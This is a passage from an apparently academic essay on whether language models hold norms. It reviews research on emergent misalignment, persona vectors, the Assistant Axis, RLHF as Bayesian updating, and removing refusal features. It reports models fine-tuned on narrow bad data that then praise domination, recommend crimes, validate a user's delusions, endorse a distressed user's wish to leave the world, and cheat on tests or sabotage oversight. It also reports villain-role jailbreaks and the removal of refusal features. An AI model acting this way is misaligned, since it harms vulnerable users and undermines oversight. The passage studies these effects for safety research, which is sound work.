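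Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning in o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model received only a score, which was higher when its own answers were inaccurate, and saw no examples of bad answers. Because a single number carries so little information about how to behave, the researchers suggest that training drew on a representation of misconduct the model already had.

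### How researchers find and test persona vectors

Around the same time, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such representations directly. *Persona Vectors* describes a method similar to the difference-of-means method used for truth. The researchers prompt a model to display a trait, prompt it again to suppress the trait, and subtract the average activations of the second set of answers from those of the first.

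They did this for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (confidently making things up), and later for optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour, in two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Adding a vector to the activations strengthened its trait and subtracting it weakened the trait. To measure this, they had another language model rate each answer from 0 to 100 and averaged over the probabilities that the judge gave to each rating:

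trait score = Σ s·p(s) / Σ p(s)

If the judge gives a probability of 0.6 to a rating of 80, 0.2 to a rating of 40 and the rest to words that aren't ratings, the score is (48 + 8)/0.8 = 70.

The vectors can also predict what a set of training examples will do to a model's character. For a question x, let y be the answer in the training data, y′ the answer the model would have given anyway, and a(x, y) the average activation over an answer. The prediction for that example is

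v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where v is the persona vector. If v is (1, 0) and the two activations are (2.5, 4) and (0.5, 1), the result is 2, and training on this answer should push the model towards the trait. An answer the model would have given anyway scores 0, however evil it is, because the model has nothing to learn from it.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) tested this score and several related ones on datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half were bad, such as insecure code or faulty arithmetic. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining the model lowered its trait score substantially, while training on only those examples raised it. Persona vectors therefore pass a demanding form of the test of information, because they identify which examples of bad code or arithmetic will make a model more evil in general.

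The meaning of "evil" here is less certain. A model steered along the evil vector generates text about wanting to dominate and to invite Hitler to dinner. This text sounds like a villain in fiction and nothing like most people who give negligent medical advice.

### The toxic persona

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to divide GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features, so they didn't have to name a trait in advance. They compared each feature's average strength before and after training on bad advice, and took the 1,000 that had increased most. They then steered the original model with each one, as strongly as they could without making more than 10% of its answers incoherent. They identified ten features that each made the original GPT-4o misaligned when added, and reduced the misalignment of the misaligned versions when subtracted.

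The most powerful of the ten features, which the researchers call the toxic persona feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. In chats, it responds to prompts that try to get past a model's safeguards by assigning it a persona. Its increase after training perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the fields the researchers examined. Most of the other nine features concern sarcasm or fiction, including satirical bad advice and descriptions of "what not to do".

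The researchers propose that a model learns many characters in pre-training, some of them bad. If it is then trained on bad advice, one way it can predict that advice better is by strengthening a character who gives it. That character also does other bad things, so the model behaves worse in general. Some of o3-mini's written reasoning fits this explanation. Before the training, the reasoning often stated that the model was answering as ChatGPT. Afterwards, it sometimes mentioned other personas, including "AntiGPT" and a "bad boy".

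Vetter and colleagues repeated the search in their four open models, comparing each misaligned model with one trained on good advice from the same field, so that changes due to the field itself would cancel out. Features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to unlock a model had grown stronger, while those for refusal, empathy, responding to a crisis and being an assistant had grown weaker. But most of the 200 features with the largest changes in each direction had no obvious connection with alignment.

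The researchers tested roughly 30 promising features in each model, and a fifth of them caused misalignment when added. One feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. Features picked at random from the same lists almost never caused misalignment, which rules out the explanation that adding any feature strongly would do so. The evidence that models use persona features is therefore stronger than the evidence that they use truth directions, which changed factual answers only slightly.

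A single villainous character doesn't explain all of this, though. In Gemma 2 9B, three features led to different kinds of misconduct in answer to the same question. One produced boasts of world domination, another strict rules about gender, and the third calls for mass mobilisation. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature increased recommendations to break the law but not factual errors, while a feature for satire did increase factual errors.

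### Wrong answers or bad character

If misconduct spreads through a character, then training data that express a character should have wider effects than data that are merely wrong. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. They took questions about health, careers and cars from Wang and colleagues and had GPT-5 answer them as an evil, a sycophantic or a hallucinating assistant. They then compared training on these answers with training on Wang and colleagues' incorrect advice.

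Models trained on the evil answers scored high for misalignment, while those trained on incorrect advice scored near zero. The evil models also kept almost all their accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, whereas training on incorrect advice lowered it. The traits carried over from one subject to another, although evil carried over less strongly than sycophancy and hallucination. Su and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is mainly a change in character, meaning stable tendencies across contexts, rather than a spread of false beliefs.

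The MMLU result supports them, because a model that still answers exam questions correctly hasn't become harmful through ignorance. The comparison between the two kinds of training data is harder to interpret. GPT-5 was prompted for "overt malice" when it wrote the evil answers, so they differ from the incorrect ones in content as well as character. A model trained on openly malicious answers about cars that then gives openly malicious answers about careers has generalised less than one trained on insecure code that then praises violence.

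The near-zero result for incorrect advice also conflicts with the other experiments. Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment after training GPT-4o on their incorrect advice, and Vetter and colleagues found misalignment rates of 23% to 27% in the same Llama model that Su and colleagues used. However, Vetter and colleagues used a different judge and different bad advice, written by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Testing both sets of advice with the same judge would show which difference matters. For now, the evidence supports the claim that an explicit character spreads easily, but not the claim that bad advice needs one to spread.

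### Persona vectors as gateways

Beckmann and Butlin call persona vectors gateway features, meaning single directions that control access to a wide repertoire of behaviour. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes every file in a folder. The model then gave malicious answers to general questions, including the one about dinner guests. Since an example about deleting files can't teach a model whom to invite to dinner, Beckmann and Butlin infer that the network already contained the steps leading to such answers, and that fine-tuning only made them accessible.

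A small calculation shows why training might take this route. Suppose a model's tendency to give bad answers in some field is

s = 3p + c

where p is a persona setting that all fields share and c is a setting for that field alone. Training on bad code raises s for code by changing each setting in proportion to its effect on s, so p rises by three units for every one that c rises. The tendency to write bad code goes up by 3 × 3 + 1 = 10. The tendency to give bad medical advice goes up by 9, because it depends on the same p, although the training data contained no medicine. The model becomes broadly bad because this is the quickest way to become bad at one thing. Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that real training does find a steeper path when it adjusts persona vectors than when it learns the narrow behaviour alone.

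They also point out that steering along persona vectors works best in a narrow band of middle layers and has almost no effect in late ones, as we would expect if the vector selects a route that the network then follows. This is weaker support, because any feature that later layers use has to act before those layers.

Other cited experiments suggest that a persona changes a model's judgements as well as its manner. Researchers found a direction that tracks a model's preference for a task. In the default assistant, it is strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, but in the evil persona it becomes strong for phishing. Another study found that a truth direction also depends on the persona. If so, the standards of truth and harm that defenders hope to find may not stay fixed when the character changes. Some role changes have less effect, however. Models that play historical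 figures mostly keep their representations of truth, and an assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, though a model pushed further into the role does not.

### How far models drift from the Assistant

Post-training gives a chat model its default character, the helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked where this character lies among the others a model can play. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. A small number of directions accounted for 70% of the variance between roles (4 in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama). In all three models, the direction along which roles differed most ran from fantastical characters to professional ones, with the default assistant near the professional end.

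The Assistant Axis is a slightly simpler direction, which the researchers computed by subtracting the average activation across all the roles from the default assistant's activation. Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to take on another identity. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally said that Alibaba had developed it, but with steering it said it was born in São Paulo. Without steering, prompts that assigned the models a villainous role and made a harmful request worked 65% to 89% of the time. Steering towards the assistant made the models much less likely to comply.

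Lu and colleagues tested whether models leave the assistant character when no one steers them. They had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the assistant character when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation, a user who believed he was uncovering an AI's consciousness mentioned that his family was worried, and Qwen told him, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

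The latest user message predicted fairly well where a model's next reply would fall on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but poorly how far the model would move from its previous position (R² of 0.10). Lu and colleagues take this to mean that the position depends mainly on what the user has just written. They conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant. The users were simulated and none of the models was a frontier model, so current products could drift more or less than these did.

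Beckmann and Butlin see more stability. They suggest that the assistant character occupies a region that a model tends to return to and leaves only under pressure. In a small experiment, they gave Qwen a conversation in which it had come to describe itself as conscious, then edited the stored activations of its earlier replies to move them towards the assistant, without changing the text. When asked who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times, and the edited model called itself a language model all ten times. A character can therefore persist through a conversation because the model draws on its own earlier states. This would make a bad character persist as well as a good one.

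Lu and colleagues also found a way to limit drift. At several layers, they replaced an activation h by

h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

where v is the axis and τ is a minimum. If v is (1, 0), τ is 2 and h is (0.5, 4), the new activation is (2, 4). An activation that already scores above 2 stays as it is. This reduced harmful replies to the villainous role prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge, following instructions and emotional intelligence.

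Even so, the axis measures distance from the assistant, not goodness. Qwen moved about equally far along it when prompted to play an angel or a demon, but gave more harmful answers as the demon. Across all the roles, distance from the assistant correlated only moderately with harmful replies (0.39 to 0.52).

### Two ways to read the spread of misconduct

Defenders take emergent misalignment as evidence that models already have an organised distinction between good and bad conduct. Training GPT-4o on insecure code also brought out reckless medical advice and support for tyranny, even though nobody had taught it to connect them. Without such a distinction, defenders argue, the model would have learned to write insecure code and stayed the same elsewhere. The effect also works in reverse. When Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code model on a little over a hundred examples of correct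 health advice, its misalignment fell to 0.5%, although none of the examples mentioned code.

Critics can argue from the same numbers that a model's character is too unstable to serve as a standard. If a hundred or so examples can restore it and a few thousand can ruin it, it depends on whatever data come last. The two readings are compatible, and in the toy formula they have the same cause, since p connects all the fields and a change in p changes them together. This doesn't settle whether such fragility disqualifies a norm.

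It is also unclear how organised these traits are, which matters for the test of generality. After retraining on correct health advice, the model still wrote insecure code more often than one retrained on secure code, so the narrow habit persisted after the bad character had faded. Models that had learned to cheat on programming tests became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, yet scored 0% on Wang and colleagues' main test of misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations, which seemed aligned under the usual questions but gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled a coding task. A trait that appears only in some settings is less like a general character than a habit tied to those settings.

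Alternatively, the network may group these acts by genre rather than morality. Insecure code and world domination could be linked because both suit the same sort of fictional speaker. Several of the strongest features respond to sarcasm and satire, and the steered models sound like comic-book villains. Genre can't be the full explanation, because subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice and led to fewer satirical answers. Persona features meet the test of generality better than refusal or harmfulness features do, since their effects extend from car repair to politics, but it is unclear how much of what they generalise is a moral distinction.

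### Acting out of character

Acting out of character is different from doing something wrong. If a patient teacher shouts at a pupil, calling the outburst out of character compares it with how he usually behaves. When he apologises the next day, he treats it as wrong. A miser who once leaves a large tip has also acted out of character, but has made no mistake. And a teacher who has shouted at pupils for twenty years can come to regret all of it, even though every outburst was in character. Her regret would make no sense if her character were the standard she judged herself by.

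A character is therefore a summary of dispositions, and it becomes a standard only for someone who treats departures from it as faults. Su and colleagues' definition, stable tendencies across contexts, describes dispositions. Beckmann and Butlin's definition comes closer to describing a standard because it includes values, but a value functions as a standard only if the model also applies it to its own conduct.

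In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, a model returned to character without showing regret. A user told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and it gave unethical advice. After the user made several ordinary requests for explanations, Qwen's activations moved back into the assistant's range, and when the user asked how to get a fake passport, it refused in half of the repeated runs. The user's change of subject had brought the assistant back. Regret would have involved withdrawing the advice on insider trading.

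The reasoning of o3-mini comes a little closer. The model labels its own persona a "bad boy", so it seems to classify its conduct by the ordinary standard even while breaking that standard. Its misconduct would then breach a norm that it represents. But the label did not stop the misconduct and may have helped produce it.

Possible error is therefore the hardest test for persona features to pass. Like the refusal switch, a feature that sets a model's character can't misrepresent it. There may be one exception. Beckmann and Butlin found that while Qwen processes a user's message, its position on the Assistant Axis hardly depends on the character it has been playing. They suggest that the network uses the axis at that point to represent the user. If so, the feature could misrepresent the user, though still not the model's own character.

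When GPT-4o recommends robbing a bank after being trained on car advice, it is acting in its new character. Calling the answer a mistake means judging the model by its earlier assistant character or by a standard independent of its character.

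## What next-token training supplies and what later training adds

GPT-4o's training produced both the helpful assistant and the character that recommended robbing a bank. The defenders' third premise is that the features behind such characters arose from fitting probabilities. Pre-training does fit probabilities, but to text as people happened to write it, and it isn't obvious how that could produce a standard. Part of the difficulty is that "norm" can mean either what is typical or what is required, as Hristova and colleagues noted.

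### What is typical and what is required

If most drivers on a road exceed the speed limit, speeding is typical there but still illegal. Someone who knows only how fast people drive can predict the traffic but has no grounds for telling a driver that she did something wrong.

Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, offers a precise measure of what is typical. A structure is any characteristic of a text that someone cares about, with a score α(y) between 0 and 1 for how fully a text y exhibits it. The structure default for a prompt x is the expected score over everything the model might write next:

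⟨α⟩(x) = Σ P(y | x) α(y)

Suppose a model has three possible continuations with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and scores 1, 0 and 1. The default is 0.7 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.8.

To estimate some defaults, Rios-Sialer had Claude 3.5 Haiku write short love stories about a nurse. It wrote 201 with no set opening and 201 for each of four openings, and three other language models judged them. With no set opening, the default was 0.726 for a female nurse, 0.017 for a male nurse and 0.990 for a couple of different sexes. When the story had to begin "At the altar, the nurse and", the default for a same-sex couple was 0.033. Adding "his partner" raised it to 0.199. In some of those stories, the model introduced a second character and still made the nurse a woman.

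These numbers describe what the model tends to write, and they don't make a story about a male nurse a mistake. The tendency changes with the prompt, so a story about two men is far from the default before the word "his" appears and close to it afterwards. The default isn't a target either. If half of a model's outputs were fully toxic and half harmless, its default for toxicity would be 0.5, while its developers would want 0. Their preference for 0 depends on a standard that the default doesn't contain. People also have to judge what matters when they choose which structures to score, before they measure anything.

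What people typically write can still carry information about what they require, because they write about what they approve of and condemn. A model predicting the next line after a character lies to her sister will do better if it represents that people usually object to lying. Learning to predict text could therefore produce a representation of what people require as a by-product.

### A moral direction in BERT

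In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) looked for such a representation in BERT, an older model that learned by filling in blanked-out words. They turned verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" and computed an embedding for each question, a list of numbers that represents the whole sentence. They took the direction along which these embeddings varied most as the moral direction. Multiplying any phrase's embedding by this direction gives a score, which they scaled so that "kill people" scored −1.

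To compare BERT's scores with people's opinions, the researchers in one study asked 29 students 117 yes-or-no moral questions. Some concerned bare actions such as "kill", and others added context, as in "kill time", which changed the students' answers considerably. BERT's scores correlated well with the answers of these students and of people recruited online.

The direction accounted for 25.64% of the variance, and no other leading direction tracked moral opinion well. This is less surprising because the team had picked the verbs to cover clearly good, clearly bad and neutral actions. The embeddings also came from SBERT, a version of BERT with further training in comparing sentences, so they weren't produced only by training to fill in blanks. Another sentence encoder showed no single clear direction.

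Schramowski and colleagues call their notion of morality descriptive and deny that BERT offers a view on what is actually right. Some of BERT's scores support this. It gave a low score to having a gun even "to defend myself", and slightly different scores to marrying a girlfriend and marrying a boyfriend. The researchers also used the direction to guide another model, GPT-2, away from toxic text. This shows that the direction is useful, but not that BERT relied on it for anything, so on the five tests the result is evidence that BERT contains the information but not that it uses it.

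### Persona vectors during pre-training

Researchers can watch directions form during pre-training because some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved along the way. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B to trace four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. A base model doesn't reliably obey an instruction to be evil, so the researchers described a character called Alex, who "operates with intent to cause harm", and let the model continue from a situation such as Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet. They also described a harmless Alex, for the contrast that Chen and colleagues' method uses.

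Usable steering vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training. They may form earlier, but the method works only once the model can write coherently. Steering towards evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, whereas humour had barely emerged by the end of pre-training. Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the finished assistant, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions. The effects were moderate. In one test, steering raised the average evil score from 1.5 to 12.7 out of 100.

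The team then followed the vectors through post-training. After the model was trained on demonstrations of good replies, steering it towards impoliteness had less effect, but steering towards evil and sycophancy didn't weaken until direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of replies, with one in each pair marked as preferred. A final stage of reinforcement learning changed little. The results were broadly similar in a second model, Apertus 8B, except that vectors for evil extracted during most of its pre-training hardly affected the finished assistant.

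This is the best direct evidence for the premise. Predicting text that nobody had labelled as evil or harmless was enough to produce a direction that separates the two and influences what the model writes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the personas learned in pretraining and only adjusts how strongly the model expresses them. But they traced character traits, not the refusal or harmfulness directions, so the result supports the premise only for persona features.

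Pre-training also does not determine which end of the direction to aim for. A base model continues a story about a cruel Alex as readily as one about a kind Alex, depending on the text so far. In the example of the two imaginary models with the same harm score h but different weights w, pre-training has produced something like h, and the context determines whether that score pushes the text toward harm or away from it. A lasting push away from evil appeared only when training included preferences.

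### A persona subspace that precedes bad training

Persona features could exist early and still play no part in emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples leads to misconduct in other areas. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compares two explanations of this spread. In the first, the bad examples are evidence about who wrote them, and the model updates a representation of the author that it uses on every topic. In the second, the spread is a side effect of optimisation, because some of the directions that serve the narrow task also happen to affect other behaviour.

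Nadaf looked for the author representation in Qwen2.5 14B before any bad fine-tuning. The model wrote a reply under a neutral prompt, then processed that reply twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the same speaker as careful. Since the words were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. Four directions, which together span a subspace, captured most of this difference in each of four subject areas, including code and sport.

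The persona subspaces for different subjects had an average overlap of 0.513, where 1 means identical and chance would give about 0.0008. Writing-style subspaces built in the same way overlapped more across subjects (0.801), so this kind of overlap isn't specific to personas. But the shared persona subspace had an overlap of only 0.182 with the shared style subspace and 0.097 with the shared topic subspace, so most of it reflects neither style nor topic.

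The interventions used the persona subspace exactly as Nadaf had extracted it. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice made 27.7% of answers to unrelated questions misaligned.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations throughout the bad fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% (random subspace of equal dimension removed) |
| Add the subspace to the original model, at the highest dose that kept answers coherent | 45.4% | None (random vector of equal length added) |
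| Keep the subspace out of the weight updates instead | 26.6% | 26.7% (updates left alone) |

Removing the subspace after fine-tuning, while the model was answering, eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. The subspace therefore seems to matter more for acquiring the bad character than for expressing it. Other researchers had separately trained three models on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and these models had also shifted in nearly the same direction (0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes).

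The removal result is harder to interpret because the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was training on. The intervention may have removed its ability to represent any bad character, not a specific route to misconduct. The random subspace had the same number of dimensions but may have carried much less of the network's activity. The persona subspace also overlapped considerably with the direction for the assistant character, but Nadaf ruled out this overlap as the explanation by showing that removing only the part at right angles to that direction still brought misalignment to 0.0%.

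Evidence that the model infers an author's intentions is weaker. Nadaf compared the first training step on insecure code with the first step on the same code presented as material for a security course. The step without the course framing shifted the model further towards misaligned answers on 69% of 75 test prompts. But a first step on ordinary chat pointed slightly more towards misaligned answers than either. When the trained models answered freely, those trained on the course version gave misaligned answers at least as often as those trained on the version without the framing (4.5% to 8.0% of answers, against 1.8% to 5.2%).

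The main limitation of this evidence for the defenders' premise is that Qwen2.5 14B had already gone through post-training when Nadaf extracted the subspace. "Pre-existing" therefore means only that the subspace existed before the bad fine-tuning, and post-training might have built or sharpened it. The OLMo checkpoints make an origin in pre-training more likely, but they belong to a different model, and their directions were extracted with a different method.

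### Post-training as the choice of a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah 2026), from Anthropic, proposes a general account of such findings. In this account, pre-training teaches a network a distribution over characters, and each post-training example is evidence about which of them the assistant is. Insecure code is more likely to come from someone malicious, subversive or sarcastic than from a competent and honest helper, so training on it gives those characters more weight. When the user explicitly asks for insecure code, writing it is not evidence of bad character, and training on the same code no longer causes broad misalignment. The account also covers examples with no moral content. A model trained to use archaic names for birds sometimes claimed that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century.

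Some of the supporting evidence comes from comparing models before and after post-training. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually also work on the assistant made from it. The Assistant Axis that Lu and colleagues described also exists in base models, where it seems to represent human characters who resemble the assistant. Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be lopsided, because if the representations that are new in post-training are harder to interpret, researchers will mostly find the old ones. Post-training can also alter existing features, as it seems to have done in Llama, where it weakened the link between falsehood and sycophancy.

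If the account is right, pre-training supplies the candidate characters and initially weights them by how typical they are. Text contains both nurses who hide dosing errors and nurses who report them, and a good predictor has to model both. Developers add the requirement to act like the nurses who report errors later, when they reinforce some answers and discourage others.

Developers can also influence the candidates. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about well-behaved AI systems to the training text. They cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of bad AI behaviour to the pre-training text made the resulting assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of good behaviour made it behave better. So even a feature that comes from pre-training alone may partly reflect someone's choice of training text.

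### Preference training as a probabilistic update

The idea that post-training updates probabilities on evidence has an exact counterpart in the mathematics of RLHF. In its usual form, RLHF adjusts a model π to maximise

E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(x) is the reward for reply x, E[r(x)] is the average reward over the model's replies, and π₀ is the model before this training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets the price of moving. Without that price, the best solution would put all the probability on the reply with the highest reward, and the model would repeat it endlessly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that with the penalty the best solution is

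π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the old model as the prior and exp(r/β) in the place of the evidence.

Suppose a player's partner has just cheated her, and the old model gives a probability of 0.8 to her retaliating and 0.2 to her forgiving him. Human raters prefer forgiveness, so retaliating has a reward of 0 and forgiving a reward of 2, and β is 1. Retaliating then has a weight of 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.8, and forgiving has a weight of 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48. Dividing each by their sum, 2.28, gives probabilities of about 0.35 for retaliating and 0.65 for forgiving. With β at 4, the penalty for departing from the old model is larger, and the probabilities are about 0.71 and 0.29.

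*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof of the general result. Solving the formula for r and substituting it into the objective gives β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum, zero, when π equals π*.

Real training only approximates this. Korbak and colleagues note that a network may be unable to represent π* exactly, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early.

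The formula gives defenders some support. A reply with a prior probability of 0 stays at 0 whatever its reward, so in this idealised picture preference training only reweights replies the old model could already give. But the prior doesn't determine the reward. If the raters had preferred revenge and the rewards were reversed, the same calculation would give 0.97 for retaliating and 0.03 for forgiving.

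The formula can also produce any new distribution over the same replies if one sets r(x) = β log(π*(x)/π₀(x)), so turning an honest assistant into a liar is a Bayesian update in this sense too. We therefore can't conclude from the probabilistic form of preference training that the resulting standard came from probabilities. Korbak and colleagues describe the evidence in this update as the assumption that the model is optimal according to the reward, whereas ordinary evidence is something a person observes, such as wet pavement when she wonders whether it has rained.

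### Predicting what people do

If preference training moves a model away from how people behave, it should make the model worse at predicting them. Shapira and colleagues tested this with 120 pairs of models, each a base model and an aligned version from the same developer. The models predicted 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round games. Each model processed the game so far, and the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to options such as "accept" and "reject" with the player's choice.

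The base model did better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons, including most of those in each of the four kinds of game: bargaining, persuasion, negotiation, and repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. The result didn't depend on the prompt's format, since base models still won about five times as often when both models received identical text.

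Aligned models predicted people's choices better than base models did when there were no earlier rounds to respond to. They won about four times as often as base models on games that people played only once, with a lead in all 12 types, and about twice as often on choices between two lotteries. They also did better in the first round of longer games. Shapira and colleagues explain that people bluff, retaliate and return favours after several rounds, but stay closer to the textbook solution in a single round. For the one-round games, that solution is the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only her own choice. It had a correlation of 0.62 with people's choices, and the aligned models' predictions were closer to it than the base models' predictions.

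The researchers call the aligned models normative because social scientists distinguish theories of how people should act from descriptions of how they do act. If people in the cheated player's position really retaliate 80% of the time, the old model's 0.8 is the right prediction and the new model's 0.35 is a poor one, though it may be better advice.

However, "normative" here covers both the behaviour that raters approve of, such as fairness and cooperation, and the solution that game theory recommends. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, which few raters would approve of. Being closer to the equilibrium is therefore not direct evidence that a model is closer to what people endorse. One-round games are also common in training text, so aligned models may do well on them because they are better at reproducing textbook answers.

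The losses in longer games are more informative. If post-training only continued to fit human behaviour, we would not expect it to make predictions so consistently worse, so it seems to fit the models to something else.

### Whether the reward comes from outside

Critics can argue that r(x) brings in structure from outside the model. In the example, the old model supplied the 0.8 and the 0.2, but people supplied the 0 and the 2. Hristova and colleagues mean something close to this when they describe alignment as imposing norms on a statistical model. Korbak and colleagues mention other choices that shape the reward, including which raters to hire and what guidelines to give them. These choices also bear on whether raters have the authority to set a standard.

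Defenders can accept this and reply that a reward achieves little by itself. Raters compare only a tiny share of the replies a model could give, and its behavior in all other cases depends on the features available to training. The reward function is usually a language model too, so it extends the raters' rankings to new replies using concepts from its own pre-training. They can also point out that children learn norms from other people's corrections, and nobody concludes from this that adults have no norms of their own.

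The comparison with children shows that a standard can come from an outside source and still count as a standard. But the comparison assumes an outside source, which is inconsistent with the narrow form of the premise. If "fitting probabilities" means pre-training alone, the premise is well supported for persona directions and plausible for a distinction between what people approve of and what they condemn, but not supported for a lasting preference for one side of that distinction. If the phrase also includes preference training, the premise covers that preference too, but only because fitting probabilities then includes fitting a reward that people chose.

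Wang and colleagues easily repaired their insecure-code model, which defenders might take as evidence that pre-training makes good conduct easier to train than bad. But that model had previously been a helpful assistant, so its quick recovery may be due more to its earlier post-training than to anything it learned by predicting text.

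## Whether fragile features are too shallow to carry norms

Small amounts of further training can spoil a model's character or restore it, as they did with GPT-4o. Critics call dispositions that change this easily shallow, and conclude that they are not norms. But "shallow" can mean that a disposition is easy to remove, that it depends on surface cues, or that it is cut off from deliberation. Suppose a night porter has to keep strangers out of a building. He might let anyone in after two glasses of wine. He might admit any stranger in a good coat, even when sober. Or he might judge strangers well but not know what to do when one is bleeding on the doorstep. He could have any of these failings without the others, so each kind of shallowness needs its own evidence.

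### Whether a norm can be easy to remove

The argument from ease of removal runs as follows:

1. Researchers can stop a chat model from refusing by removing one internal feature, at little cost and with little effect on the rest of its behaviour.
2. Nobody could remove a norm so cheaply from a person who held it, because it would be tied to her other beliefs and aims.
3. So the feature is not a norm, and neither is the habit of refusing that depends on it.

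The claim about chat models is roughly true of the open models in the refusal experiments, although the direction that researchers removed carried more than refusal. The claim about people is weaker. If the models had kept refusing after the removal, the feature would have failed the test of use and critics could fairly have called it idle, so they can't also treat the loss of refusals as evidence against it.

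How easily a feature can be removed also depends on who attempts it. A researcher with an open model can read and alter every activation, and nobody has that kind of access to a person. Human norms seem stubborn because we see them survive argument and temptation, but they do not always survive injury. Damage to parts of the frontal lobes can leave a tactful man making crude remarks to strangers, and some such patients can still explain why the remarks are inappropriate. It would be odd to conclude that he had no norm of politeness before the injury.

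Models can show a similar split. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning stopped refusals but barely changed the harm scores. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, looked for the same split within a single reply. They sampled activations every 25 tokens from harmful and harmless replies and trained a simple probe to tell the two kinds apart. The probe did poorly with activations at the latest word of the reply. But when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, the activations there separated the two kinds with over 99.5% accuracy. This held across several model families, including gpt-oss and a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1.

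In many models, inserting the marker also restored refusals. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 stopped and refused less than 25% of the time once a reply contained 100 tokens of harmful text. With the marker, it refused over 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens. The DeepSeek model refused less reliably, but the probe was almost perfectly accurate on it too. This accuracy is not very surprising, because a reply hundreds of tokens long contains the harm in plain words. Still, the results show that a judgement of harm can remain in the network after refusal has failed, and that in some models it can still lead to a refusal.

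Critics have a good answer to the comparison with brain damage. The tactful man's norm had led him to apologise when he slipped, feel embarrassed for others and correct his children, and some of this survived the injury. If a norm constrains nothing once a single component is gone, it was never connected to the rest of the system. This seems to be true of a model that loses one direction and then gives criminal advice in its usual cheerful tone.

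This version of the argument concerns how many connections a norm has, which researchers can measure, rather than how much is lost when the norm is removed. Suppose a model refuses whenever at least one of three independent mechanisms is triggered, and a harmful request triggers each with a probability of 0.63. The model refuses such a request with a probability of 1 − 0.37³, or about 0.95. Removing one mechanism lowers this to 1 − 0.37², or about 0.86. A second model with a single mechanism that is triggered with a probability of 0.95 refuses about as often at first, but never refuses after losing it. Wollschläger and colleagues' evidence of several refusal mechanisms suggests that some real models do not rely entirely on one mechanism.

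Extra routes to refusal make refusal more robust, but they don't make it more of a norm. The critics' point requires connections to other kinds of conduct, such as warning the user, asking what the information is for, or withdrawing an answer. The harm judgement has at least one connection beyond refusal, because models can use it to answer questions about harm. Its link to refusal is weaker evidence of a norm if it needs a formatting marker to work, because the model may have learned to object only at a particular place in a conversation, whatever harm it does elsewhere.

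### Reading obligation into "must"

A norm applies to a case because of what the case is. Someone who relies on an accidental sign will therefore follow the norm only as long as the sign happens to match the case. Some critics argue that language models' normative judgements depend on such surface cues.

Park, Lee and Choi (2025) tested this in *Deontological Keyword Bias* with words like "must". They took 445 statements that describe duties and 445 everyday statements that create no obligation, and asked models whether each was "deontic", meaning concerned with obligation. They then added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" and asked again. The table shows how often each model answered yes.

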